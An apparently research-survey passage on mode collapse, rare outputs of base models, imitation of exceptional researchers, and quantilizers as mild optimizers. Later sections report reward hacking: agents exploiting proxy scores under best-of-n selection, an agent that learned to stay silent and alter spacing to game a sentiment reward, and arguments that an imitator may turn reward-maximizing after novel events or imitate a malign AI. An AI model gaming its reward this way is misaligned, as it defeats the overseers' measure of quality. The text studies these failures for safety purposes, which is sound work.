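Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally correct. Even a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly also reproduces this bias. All methods that train on human ratings have this problem.

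Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. VentureBeat quotes a one-line prompt for five responses "sampled from the full distribution". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further step, in which a program draws one of the answers according to the stated probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety.

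Much of the gain from Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list, which discourages the model from repeating itself, and little from the stated probabilities. On questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asked for all of them. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 78% of the valid answers and the simple prompt covered 93%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 89% and 92%.

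These gains are compatible with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes to sampling alone can't restore the variety that post-training removes. A decoding rule only adjusts the probabilities that the model computes for a given prompt, while a new prompt makes the model compute different ones. A new prompt can bring out answers that the model can still produce but seldom gives to a plain request, as in the experiments on rare facts, but it can't bring back what training has erased from the weights.

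Both conclusions can be right, because the studies also use different baselines. Karouzos and colleagues compared trained models with their base model, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared two prompts. If prompting multiplied the finished Olmo 3 Think model's embedding distance by 2.1, the distance would rise from 0.12 to 0.25, still below the base model's 0.32.

Outputs can become more varied without matching the human distribution. Suppose 60% of people would compare time to a river, and a trained model does so 95% of the time. If the model lists five different metaphors, including the river, and the user picks one at random, the river comes up only 20% of the time, which is now too rare. Sampling by the probabilities the model lists for each metaphor would correct this only if those probabilities were accurate, and they are also text generated by the trained model. VentureBeat describes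 the outputs as more "human-like", but the gain in creative writing is only evidence that they are more varied.

Another version of the prompt asks for answers "from the tails of the distribution", which Zhang, Yu and colleagues define as those with a stated probability below 0.10, so an answer that one person in eleven gives would qualify.

### Whether any test reached the tail

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for testing variety and quality separately. Tests of the methods here measured both together, but most drew too few samples to measure how often a model gives answers with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The table gives the largest number of samples for one prompt or task and the chance that they would include at least one such answer.

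| Method | Samples | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 answer | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | 128 | 12% | Better trade-off than DPO, but falls at high α |
| Inverse probability scaling | 5,000–10,000 (molecules) | over 99% | Counted only molecules above a fixed reward |
| DivPO | 10,000 | over 99.9% | Average score held up |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 60 | 6% | Success rate rose |
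| Fine-tuning on human answers | 32 (programs) | 3% | Correctness not part of the measure |
| Raised temperature | 128 | 12% | Usually falls |
| Verbalized Sampling | a list of up to 1,000 | not comparable, because the answers aren't independent | No loss of accuracy or safety reported |

Only the tests of DivPO and inverse probability scaling used enough samples to find rare answers, but both counted distinct results instead of measuring how often a known rare answer appeared before and after training. Researchers could easily extend the test with invented people, because governments publish how common first names are. They could compare the frequency of a rare name in the base model, the trained model and the population.

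## Do models reproduce the work of exceptional researchers?

No published study appears to have measured this directly. A direct test would take an exceptional result that appeared after a base model's training data ended, and compare how often the model reaches it with an estimate of how often people working on the problem would have. The nearest evidence comes from expert reviews of research ideas, from the probabilities that models give to celebrated papers, and from chess, where ratings measure exceptional skill.

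### Discoveries that a model hasn't read about

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and testing whether it can discover special relativity. The essay's main objection is that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon accepted ideas about space and time.

This test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because its training data includes text about Einstein. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented. The model had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as relativity did with the phenomena that Lorentz explained by an aether. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when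 the names were changed. Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way, apparently because the model recognized the formula. Five episodes are very few, and picking one of two explanations is far easier than thinking of one. But the drop suggests that how well a modern model discusses famous discoveries is little evidence of whether it could make them.

A model trained only on old text avoids the problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one, TypewriterLM, and checks for leaks by asking it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 may mean that modern text got into the training data. The 1913 cutoff falls after special relativity but two years before general relativity, so only the first should appear in the training text.

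Failure on such a test would still be hard to interpret. Thousands of physicists were working in 1913 and hardly any of them were close to general relativity, so a perfect imitator of those physicists would fail nearly every time. A success would show that a model can make the discovery, but researchers would need many samples and an estimate of how often humans make it to show that the model does so too rarely.

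### The probability of celebrated papers

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, come closest to measuring this directly. They took more than two million papers published after the training cutoffs of five open models and calculated how improbable each abstract was under each model, measured as perplexity. The table gives average perplexities under Llama-3-8B.

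| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Papers cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

Celebrated papers are harder for the models to predict, but retracted papers are about equally hard. A paper's low probability therefore shows that it is unusual, but doesn't show whether it is good. Perplexity is an average per token, so small differences compound over a whole text. For an abstract of 200 tokens, a perplexity of 12.25 instead of 9.15 makes the exact wording about 10^25 times less probable.

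Even so, this doesn't show that the models underestimate exceptional work. Surprising papers are rare among people as well, and Zhang and Evans had no true probabilities for comparison, whereas LeBrun and colleagues knew them for their artificial language. A model could also predict an abstract well without being able to do any of the research it describes. Replacing words with synonyms changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so the measure doesn't depend only on phrasing. But Zhang and Evans acknowledge that it may miss advances in method or data that researchers report in ordinary language.

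*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical upper limit on how much probability a model can put on true statements that are not in its training data. The argument has three steps.

1. The expected probability on new truths is the sum, over all statements absent from the data, of the model's probability for the statement times the chance that the statement is true given the data.
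2. The model's probabilities add up to at most one, so this sum can't exceed the largest of those chances.
3. If true statements are sparse, and the data don't single out any new one as especially likely, the largest chance is about e^(−m), where m measures the sparsity. At m = 14, it is about one in 1.2 million.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it limits a person who has seen only the same data just as much. People get past this limit by running experiments, which give them new data. The third step also fits some subjects better than others. A reader can't learn from existing text the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but a new theorem may follow from axioms in any textbook, and someone who finds the proof can be certain of it.

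### Research ideas from a model and from specialists

The best-known comparison of ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers recruited 49 specialists in language processing and gave each ten days to write one research proposal on a topic chosen from a list of seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, read retrieved papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics. The researchers removed near-duplicates, had the model rank the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and kept the top ones. For a third group, one of the researchers chose the model's best ideas by hand.

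Another language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 specialists reviewed them without knowing who had written them. Each proposal received two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| | Specialists' ideas | Model's ideas, model's ranking | Model's ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, average | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Novelty, highest-rated idea | 7.00 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
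| Feasibility, average | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Overall score, average | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |
| Overall score, highest-rated idea | 6.67 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

Only the average novelty scores in the table differ by a statistically significant amount. The highest-rated ideas in both model groups also scored higher than the specialists' best, but this is weak evidence about how good each group's rare best ideas are. With 49 ideas in a group, the top 2% is a single idea, which ranked first partly because its reviewers were generous. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

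The model's ideas were also selected much more heavily than the specialists'. In a survey, the specialists placed their submitted ideas, on average, at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, and 37 of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot. The model's ideas were the seven or so ranked highest out of about 200 distinct ones per topic. If quality were normally distributed and the ranking perfect, those seven would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the model's typical idea. The study therefore compares specialists' ordinary ideas with the model's top-ranked ones, and their overall scores were close. Either the model's typical idea was much worse than a specialist's, or the ranking barely worked. The ranker agreed with the reviewers only 53% of the time, so poor ranking is at least part of the explanation.

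Removing duplicates reduced the model's 4,000 ideas to 200. As it generated more, a growing share of its ideas repeated earlier ones and the number of distinct ideas levelled off, even though each prompt listed the previous titles and told the model to avoid them. By the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, this plateau means that the ideas the model hasn't yet given together have little probability under that kind of prompt. Si and colleagues counted two ideas as duplicates when their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, so they probably merged some different ideas that shared vocabulary. The model had also been post-trained, which would have reduced its variety before the experiment.

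### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Reviewers who rate a proposal are guessing about research that nobody has done. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by specialists and some by a model. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the scores changed between the proposal and the finished paper.

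| | Model's ideas | Specialists' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher than people's on effectiveness as proposals (6.00 to 4.83) but lower as finished work (4.13 to 4.78). With so few projects, the final gap isn't statistically significant. The drop in the model's score is more informative, because reviewers of proposals overrated the model's ideas much more than they overrated people's. Choosing ideas by their proposal scores would have favored the model's, even though they scored lower when finished.

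### Studies of the kinds of idea

More recent studies cover far more ideas, but they tend to compare the kinds of ideas that models and people propose. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the best ideas of each. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) extracted the central idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to it. Nine language models then proposed new ideas from the titles and abstracts of the same earlier papers. An automatic annotator, which agreed closely with human labels on a test set, sorted every idea into one of seven categories for the gap it addressed and one of seven for its type of method.

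Only 12% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas. Methods that combine or unify existing approaches made up 5% of the human ideas and 23–39% of the models'. Individually, the better models' ideas didn't look weak. The annotator rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas about as precise as the human ones and less like boilerplate. A reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to suspect that half of them aimed to connect separate lines of work.

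The setup probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt directed the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which invites proposals to connect them. The human researchers had no such instruction, and their ideas had passed peer review, while the models' ideas had gone through no selection. Even at face value, the loss is moderate, because ideas that don't aim to connect separate work make up 88% of human ideas and 36–53% of the models', which makes them at most about two and a half times rarer among the models' ideas. The categories are too broad to show what happened to any rare kind of idea inside them.

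### Chess as a scale of skill

In chess, ratings measure players' skill, and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games by players at every level. The gap between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine chess models, called Maia, to predict the next human move. Each model learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Each was most accurate, at 51–53%, on players near its own band, usually one band higher. The models trained on the weakest and strongest bands chose the same move 65% of the time. Most moves therefore don't depend on skill, and a model has to learn the difference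 between strong and weak players from the minority of moves where they differ.

The Maia models show that prediction can capture a particular level of skill, including its typical mistakes, if the data is labeled by skill and there is plenty of it for each level. They don't cover the masters. The average rating on Lichess, the website that supplied the games, was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. A successor, Maia-2, is a single model that takes the player's rating category as an input. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), its top category contains everyone rated 2000 or more, so a good club player and a world champion get the same label. The model can only learn a blend of the players in that category, most of whom are club players.

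Later models handle the top of the rating scale better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which takes a player's rating as a numerical input and predicts 57% of human moves. Most games on Lichess are between average players, so the researchers resampled the data to give all skill levels equal weight. That correction requires a skill label for every game, and nobody has such labels for all scientific writing.

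*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) has the most relevant result for a human prior. Its model, Allie, learned from 91 million human games and also takes ratings as input. Allie played 7,483 games on Lichess against people rated between 1000 and 2600. When it only sampled moves at the requested rating, its strength fell well short of matching its opponents' across that range. When it also searched ahead, using its own predictions of who would win, the average gap in rating was 49 points, or an expected score of about 57 to 43. With search, it played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, who are in the top 0.4% of Lichess players.

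So a model conditioned to play like a grandmaster still needed something beyond imitation to do so. Grandmasters calculate many moves ahead, and a network that outputs the next move in one step has to approximate the result of that calculation without carrying it out. This resembles the Sudoku example, in which an imitator fills in the grid as a person would and gets it wrong. Allie is small, though, with 355 million parameters, and its developers found that the supply of human games limited it more than its size did. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do some of the calculation that way, if its training data include people who wrote out theirs.

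### Models that play better than their data

A model can also exceed everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three models on Lichess games, using only players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data was the text of the games, without board images or ratings. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. At temperature 1, where a model imitates its data faithfully, neither surpassed the players it had learned from.

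A model can play better than the people it imitates when it is sampled at low temperature, because this works like a majority vote. Suppose every player in the data finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random, so each bad move appears 10% of the time. A model that samples faithfully also plays the best move 40% of the time, so it is as good as the players. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because the players' errors are scattered and their correct choices coincide. The same happens if each player is good at a different part of the game and plays randomly elsewhere. The researchers also prove that faithful sampling can never beat the best contributor in their setting, because the model's average result is then the average of the contributors' results.

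The vote has the opposite effect on a rare master. Suppose one player in a thousand sees a winning sacrifice, and the others all make the same natural move. A model that samples faithfully plays the sacrifice about once in a thousand games. At a temperature of 0.5, the rate falls to about one in a million, and near zero the model almost never plays it. A vote can't distinguish a master's move from a blunder, because few players make either. Recovering the sacrifice would require sampling at temperature 1 and a judge who can recognize a winning move.

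Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that their results are evidence only for the removal of errors, not for solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and the researchers suggest that those players' moves were too alike for a vote to help. They found less variety in stronger players' moves, though they measured this only in positions that appeared more than a hundred times. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play much better than 1500 without seeing the board, whatever its training data, since all three models ended up near that rating.

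If research resembles chess in this respect, a model sampled at low temperature could make fewer mistakes than most researchers and still almost never produce an exceptional idea. It would score well in studies that measure average quality.

### Asking for an exceptional author

A prompt can change which people a model imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what text would come next given that the prompt exists. To predict well, it has to infer who probably wrote the prompt and under what circumstances. In one example, a model reads about a researcher starting a project and then predicts a report from a year later, which requires it to predict the work in between.

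A calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose exceptional researchers write one in 10,000 of the texts in some field, one in 100 of their plans is brilliant, and nobody else's are. Then one plan in a million is brilliant. A prompt's strength is how many times more likely it is to come before an exceptional researcher's text than before anyone else's. If the model has learned all these frequencies, Bayes' rule gives the following.

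| Strength of the prompt | Outputs written as the exceptional researcher | Brilliant plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.01% | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 1 in 110 |

Without any selection, a strong prompt makes the brilliant plan about 9,000 times more common, but no prompt can raise its rate above the researcher's own, one in 100. Strong prompts are also hard to write. A label such as "by a world-renowned mathematician" appears above much journalism, parody and fiction, so it may be weak evidence that a mathematician wrote what follows. Several pages of notes that only an exceptional mathematician could have written would be much stronger evidence, but the user would need to have them.

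The table also assumes that the model has learned what makes the exceptional researcher's plans brilliant. Predictive training favours learning the differences that most reduce the loss, and an author's vocabulary, notation and favourite topics affect nearly every token. If the model has learned only those, the prompt will produce ordinary plans in the researcher's style. Allie is the closest thing to a test of this, and giving it a high rating was not enough to make it play at that level. *UniMaia* (2026) describes the similar practice of prompting a language model with the header of a game between Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov, two of the strongest players in history.

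Hubinger and colleagues are optimistic about conditioning, which they call the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They expect a model to learn prediction itself more reliably than other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. They also set out limits:

- A user can condition only on observations, not on facts. A web address or a byline is also just text, and someone could have faked it.
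- The model can produce only the kinds of thing that could have entered its training data. If exceptional researchers discard their best early guesses without writing them down, no prompt will bring those out.
- The model may draw the wrong inference from a condition. In their example, someone moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area, and a model that doesn't know he grew up there concludes that he is going home to his family.
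- The model may predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without the user noticing.

The last point matters more as AI systems do more research. If a prompt describes an extraordinary result dated in the near future, the model may infer that an AI system produced it. The model would then imitate that system, and people's trust in human behaviour wouldn't carry over to its output.

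Dierking and colleagues found that post-training can weaken a model's ability to take a perspective its user describes, so a base model is probably the better one to ask.

### The bearing of frontier systems' successes

The strongest AI systems of 2026 solve research-level problems in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues describe systems that generate research ideas, run experiments and draft papers. All of them started from a base model that learned to predict mostly human text, but this doesn't show that the base model already contained this work and that further training only brought it out.

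The tilting formula shows how weak that inference is. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, reward training can make an output up to 485 million times as common. If a trained system finds a proof in one attempt out of ten, the base model may have given that proof a probability as low as one in five billion. Even this limit doesn't hold when developers train without a penalty or with one of the incorrect estimates of it.

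Training can also strengthen skills that the base model rarely combines. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, and the base model takes each one once in a hundred times. It will write the whole proof about once in 10^20 attempts. Reinforcement learning on easier problems, each of which needs only one or two of these steps, could raise the chance of each step to one half. The trained model would then write the whole proof about once in a thousand attempts, although nobody rewarded it for that proof. A mild optimizer that samples from the base model would in practice never find the proof, even though the base model can take every step in it.

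He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested such training on a small scale in *GIANTS*. They built 17,000 examples from eight scientific fields, each pairing a paper's main insight with the earlier papers it drew on, and rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for proposing insights similar to the real one. A separate model that predicts citations scored the trained model's insights above its base model's in 68% of comparisons. Some of this improvement could come from clearer writing, which human raters also noticed. The comparison measures what training added to the base model.

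Mathematics is also unusually easy to optimize for, because a program can check many proofs. Without such a checker, success depends on judges, and the reviewers in the two studies of research ideas gave high marks to proposals that did worse when carried out. A frontier system's failure at open-ended research would therefore also be ambiguous, because the base model might have lacked good ideas or training might have rewarded ideas that only sounded good.

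Studies that sample directly from base models, such as the one by Yue and colleagues, give better evidence about a human prior. But their competition problems have known solutions and thousands of people can solve them, so success on them falls far short of exceptional research.

A new proof by an optimized system is an example of exceptional work that can't be in an older base model's training data. Researchers could use importance sampling, with the proof's key idea as the hint, to estimate how often the older model would produce that idea unprompted. A one-sentence statement of the idea might be short enough for a reliable estimate.

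## How much selection would a mild optimizer need if the tail has thinned?

Nobody has measured how much rarer excellent research is in a base model's outputs than in people's, so we can only work out what a thinned tail would cost from assumed numbers. Assume the following:

- One in 10,000 of the research plans that people write is excellent.
- One in 200,000 of the model's plans is excellent, so excellent plans are 20 times rarer in the model.
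- A score ranks every excellent plan above every other plan.

A quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction q of its base distribution. To return only excellent plans, it needs a q no larger than their frequency in that distribution.

| | Selecting from people's plans | Selecting from the model's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of excellent plans | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Largest q that keeps only excellent plans | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
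| Ceiling on hidden cost, relative to the base distribution | 10,000 times | 200,000 times |
| Selection, log₂(1/q) | 13.3 bits | 17.6 bits |
| Samples for a 95% chance of at least one excellent plan | about 30,000 | about 600,000 |

The quantilizer's guarantee caps hidden cost at 1/q. Each bit of selection halves the set of candidates, and the thinner tail requires a little over four more bits. The last row is about three times 1/q because 10,000 draws from people's plans would have only a 63% chance of including an excellent one.

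Developers could leave q at 0.0001 and keep the ceiling at 10,000, but then only 5% of the selected plans would be excellent, and the rest would be the next best by score. No other rule avoids this trade-off. If a rule makes no plan more than t times as likely as the model does, its chance of returning an excellent plan is at most t/200,000. For the rule to return an excellent plan half the time, t must be at least 100,000.

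Samples also have to be scored. An expert who spent ten minutes on each plan would need about two and a half working years to read 30,000 and about 50 years to read 600,000, so a program or another model has to do the scoring.

### If harmful plans thin out too

An excellent research plan can still carry a hazard that the score doesn't measure. If one in a million of people's plans carries a $10 million hazard, as in the earlier example of concealed flaws, the average is $10 per plan. In the worst case, every hazardous plan is also excellent.

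| Base distribution | Hazardous plans | Largest share of the selection that is hazardous | Largest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in a million | 1% | $100,000 |
| Model, hazards also 20 times rarer | 1 in 20 million | 1% | $100,000 |
| Model, hazards as common as among people | 1 in a million | 20% | $2 million |
| Model, hazards three times as common | 3 in a million | 60% | $6 million |

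If the model loses excellent and hazardous plans at the same rate, the optimizer needs twenty times as many samples but is no less safe. Selection becomes more dangerous only when excellent plans thin out more than hazardous ones. These are worst-case results. If hazards are unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at the base distribution's average however strict the selection is.

### Small deficits over many steps

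A model could make excellent plans 20 times rarer without a large error at any one step, because small shortfalls multiply from step to step. If a plan has 20 steps and the model gives each one 80% of the probability that people give it, the whole plan becomes about 87 times rarer (0.8^20 is about 0.0115). The table shows how quickly this effect grows.

| Share of human probability kept at each step | Plan of 20 steps | Plan of 100 steps |
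|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2 times rarer | 2.7 times rarer |
| 95% | 2.8 times rarer | 170 times rarer |
| 90% | 8 times rarer | 38,000 times rarer |
| 80% | 87 times rarer | 5 billion times rarer |

With the 80% figure, an excellent plan that appears about once in 10,000 human plans would appear about once in 870,000 of the model's. It would take about 2.6 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

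The factor-of-20 deficit assumed earlier corresponds to a model that gives each of 20 steps 86% of the probability people give it. A shortfall that small is hard to detect at any single step. If people take a step 1% of the time and the model takes it 0.86% of the time, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 18,000 samples at that point in the plan, even if the human rate is known exactly.

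The model's errors compound this way only if they mostly go in the same direction. If the model gives half the steps 80% of their human probability and the other half 120%, a 20-step plan becomes only 1.5 times rarer. LeBrun and colleagues found that small models mostly underestimate the probability of rare sentences, which suggests a common direction, but nobody has checked this for the steps of a research plan.

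### Selecting at each step

The search would take much less computation if a checker could recognize each correct step as it appeared. If all 20 steps of the excellent plan are equally likely, each has a probability of about 63% among people and 54% in the model. Finding the plan one step at a time would take an average of about 32 single-step draws from people and 37 from the model, instead of 10,000 and 200,000 complete plans, so thinning would barely affect the amount of computation needed.

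Choosing the right step every time would affect the guarantee as much as before, because it still makes that plan 200,000 times as likely as it is in the model. Stricter selection raises the limit much faster, and a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth of options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence up to 10^20 times as likely. When MIRI announced quantilizers, it noted that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games.

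*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of choices by assuming that each step's hidden cost depends on that step alone. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) Under this assumption, keeping the best tenth at every step multiplies the total expected cost by at most ten, however many steps there are. The post also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy under this constraint.

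The assumption fails for harms that take several steps to assemble. Suppose a plan is dangerous only if it includes three particular steps, and people take each one 1% of the time. The combination then occurs once in a million plans. If each step becomes ten times as likely, the combination becomes a thousand times as likely.

### Plans that only look excellent

The calculation so far assumes that the score identifies excellent research perfectly. Suppose instead that one plan in 20,000, whether from people or the model, is a look-alike, which scores as well as an excellent plan but is worthless. Look-alikes are then half as common as excellent plans among people's plans and ten times as common as excellent plans among the model's.

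| Base distribution | Excellent plans | Look-alikes | Excellent share of the selection | Plans to test for a 95% chance of an excellent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 67% | 3 |
| Model | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 9% | 32 |
| Model, look-alikes four times as common | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2.4% | 122 |

A stricter q doesn't raise the excellent share, because the score can't separate two plans with the same value, but it does raise the ceiling on hidden cost. The last column assumes that a full test reveals which plans are excellent. In the study by Si and colleagues, an expert needed more than 100 hours to carry out one idea. At that rate, testing 3 plans would take more than 300 hours, and testing 32 more than 3,200.

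The same thing happens if the score has random errors. If a judge passes every excellent plan and one in 1,000 of the others, 9% of the plans it passes will be excellent when people wrote them and 0.5% when the model did.

Harder selection also tends to favor outputs that the score gets wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on summaries, using a proxy score that matched the true reward except on the 5% of responses it ranked highest. Keeping the top scorer of n responses did worse than a hedged choice from about n = 50 onwards, and the best hedging scheme gave about 10% more true reward. At n = 50, the top scorer comes from the unreliable 5% about 92% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.000005 would draw from it every time.

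Hedging means spreading the choice over several high scorers, as a quantilizer does. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions at a time. With the better settings, the models completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the 43.8% achieved without steering, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. Mild selection thus reduces quality even when it prevents some errors.

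Another remedy lowers the score of outputs about which the reward model is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes this approach because reward models are often accurate only on typical samples. The penalty works if it is small for typical outputs and large for unusual ones. But if excellent research has become unusual for the model, the penalty is likely to lower its score along with the scores of outputs that exploit the reward model. To avoid this, the penalty would have to distinguish excellent research from those exploits, which the original score already had trouble doing.

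### Why the bad tail may be too thick

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect harmful behaviour to be more common in a model than among people. They analyse an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

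1. Take any program that imitates people well. Write another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. The new program is longer only by the text needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch. Call this extra length Δ bits.
3. The new program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Until the event happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
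4. Once the event happens, the imitator gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if the people it learned from would never behave that way.

If we assume Δ is 17 bits, the imitator gives this behaviour a probability of at least one in 131,000. If the behaviour also gets the highest scores, it could make up about 8% of the selection at q = 0.0001. At q = 0.000005, the stricter selection that a thinned tail requires, it could make up the whole selection.

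More training data helps very little. It raises Δ by making unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The imitator gives extra probability to simple behaviour in particular. An excellent research plan usually takes many specific steps to describe, so it gains little from this, although a few great ideas are short. A learned tail could therefore be too thin for good work and too thick for bad work, which is the worst combination in the table of hazards. The small language models of LeBrun and colleagues also had errors in both directions.

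An agent that stays close to the imitator can still behave unlike people. An imitator with a low forward KL can do things that people never do, and an agent that copies it exactly will do them too.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of an ordinary KL penalty, because in their attempts the agent either ignored a penalty or learned nothing.

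With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned that saying nothing was the easiest way to earn reward. It used much of the budget on its first few empty turns. Further silence used almost none, because a transcript full of empty turns makes Mixtral assign higher probability to more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the 256 tokens. With a budget of 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success.

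GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as the judge, preferred the untrained Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same left empty turns about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and made them more frequent for the 20-nat agent. This happened even though the divergence per token had halved, so a small divergence per token gives little protection in a long conversation.

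A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so they infer that Mixtral makes silence more likely than people do. They didn't search the training data to check this judgement.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is log(1/q). In the research example, selecting excellent plans from people (q = 0.0001) would take 9.2 nats, slightly less than the smaller of these budgets, and selecting them from the model (q = 0.000005) would take 12.2 nats, which is more. This comparison is rough, because a quantilizer limits how much likelier each output can become, while a KL budget limits only the average.

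The experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward is simple because maximizing reward is simple to describe. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it worked only because of how this reward treated empty replies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of human behaviour is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given action. Any agent kept close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to people.

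This removes the excess probability on bad behaviour, but it also makes good behaviour rarer. Suppose three plausible models give an excellent plan probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, 1 in a million, even if the first model is right. Whether the plan is still produced then depends on the people who answer the requests for help, who could supply the missing step if they know it.

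Requests for help would become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues say their approach offers a route to safe and "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible performance.

### When quantilizing beats imitation

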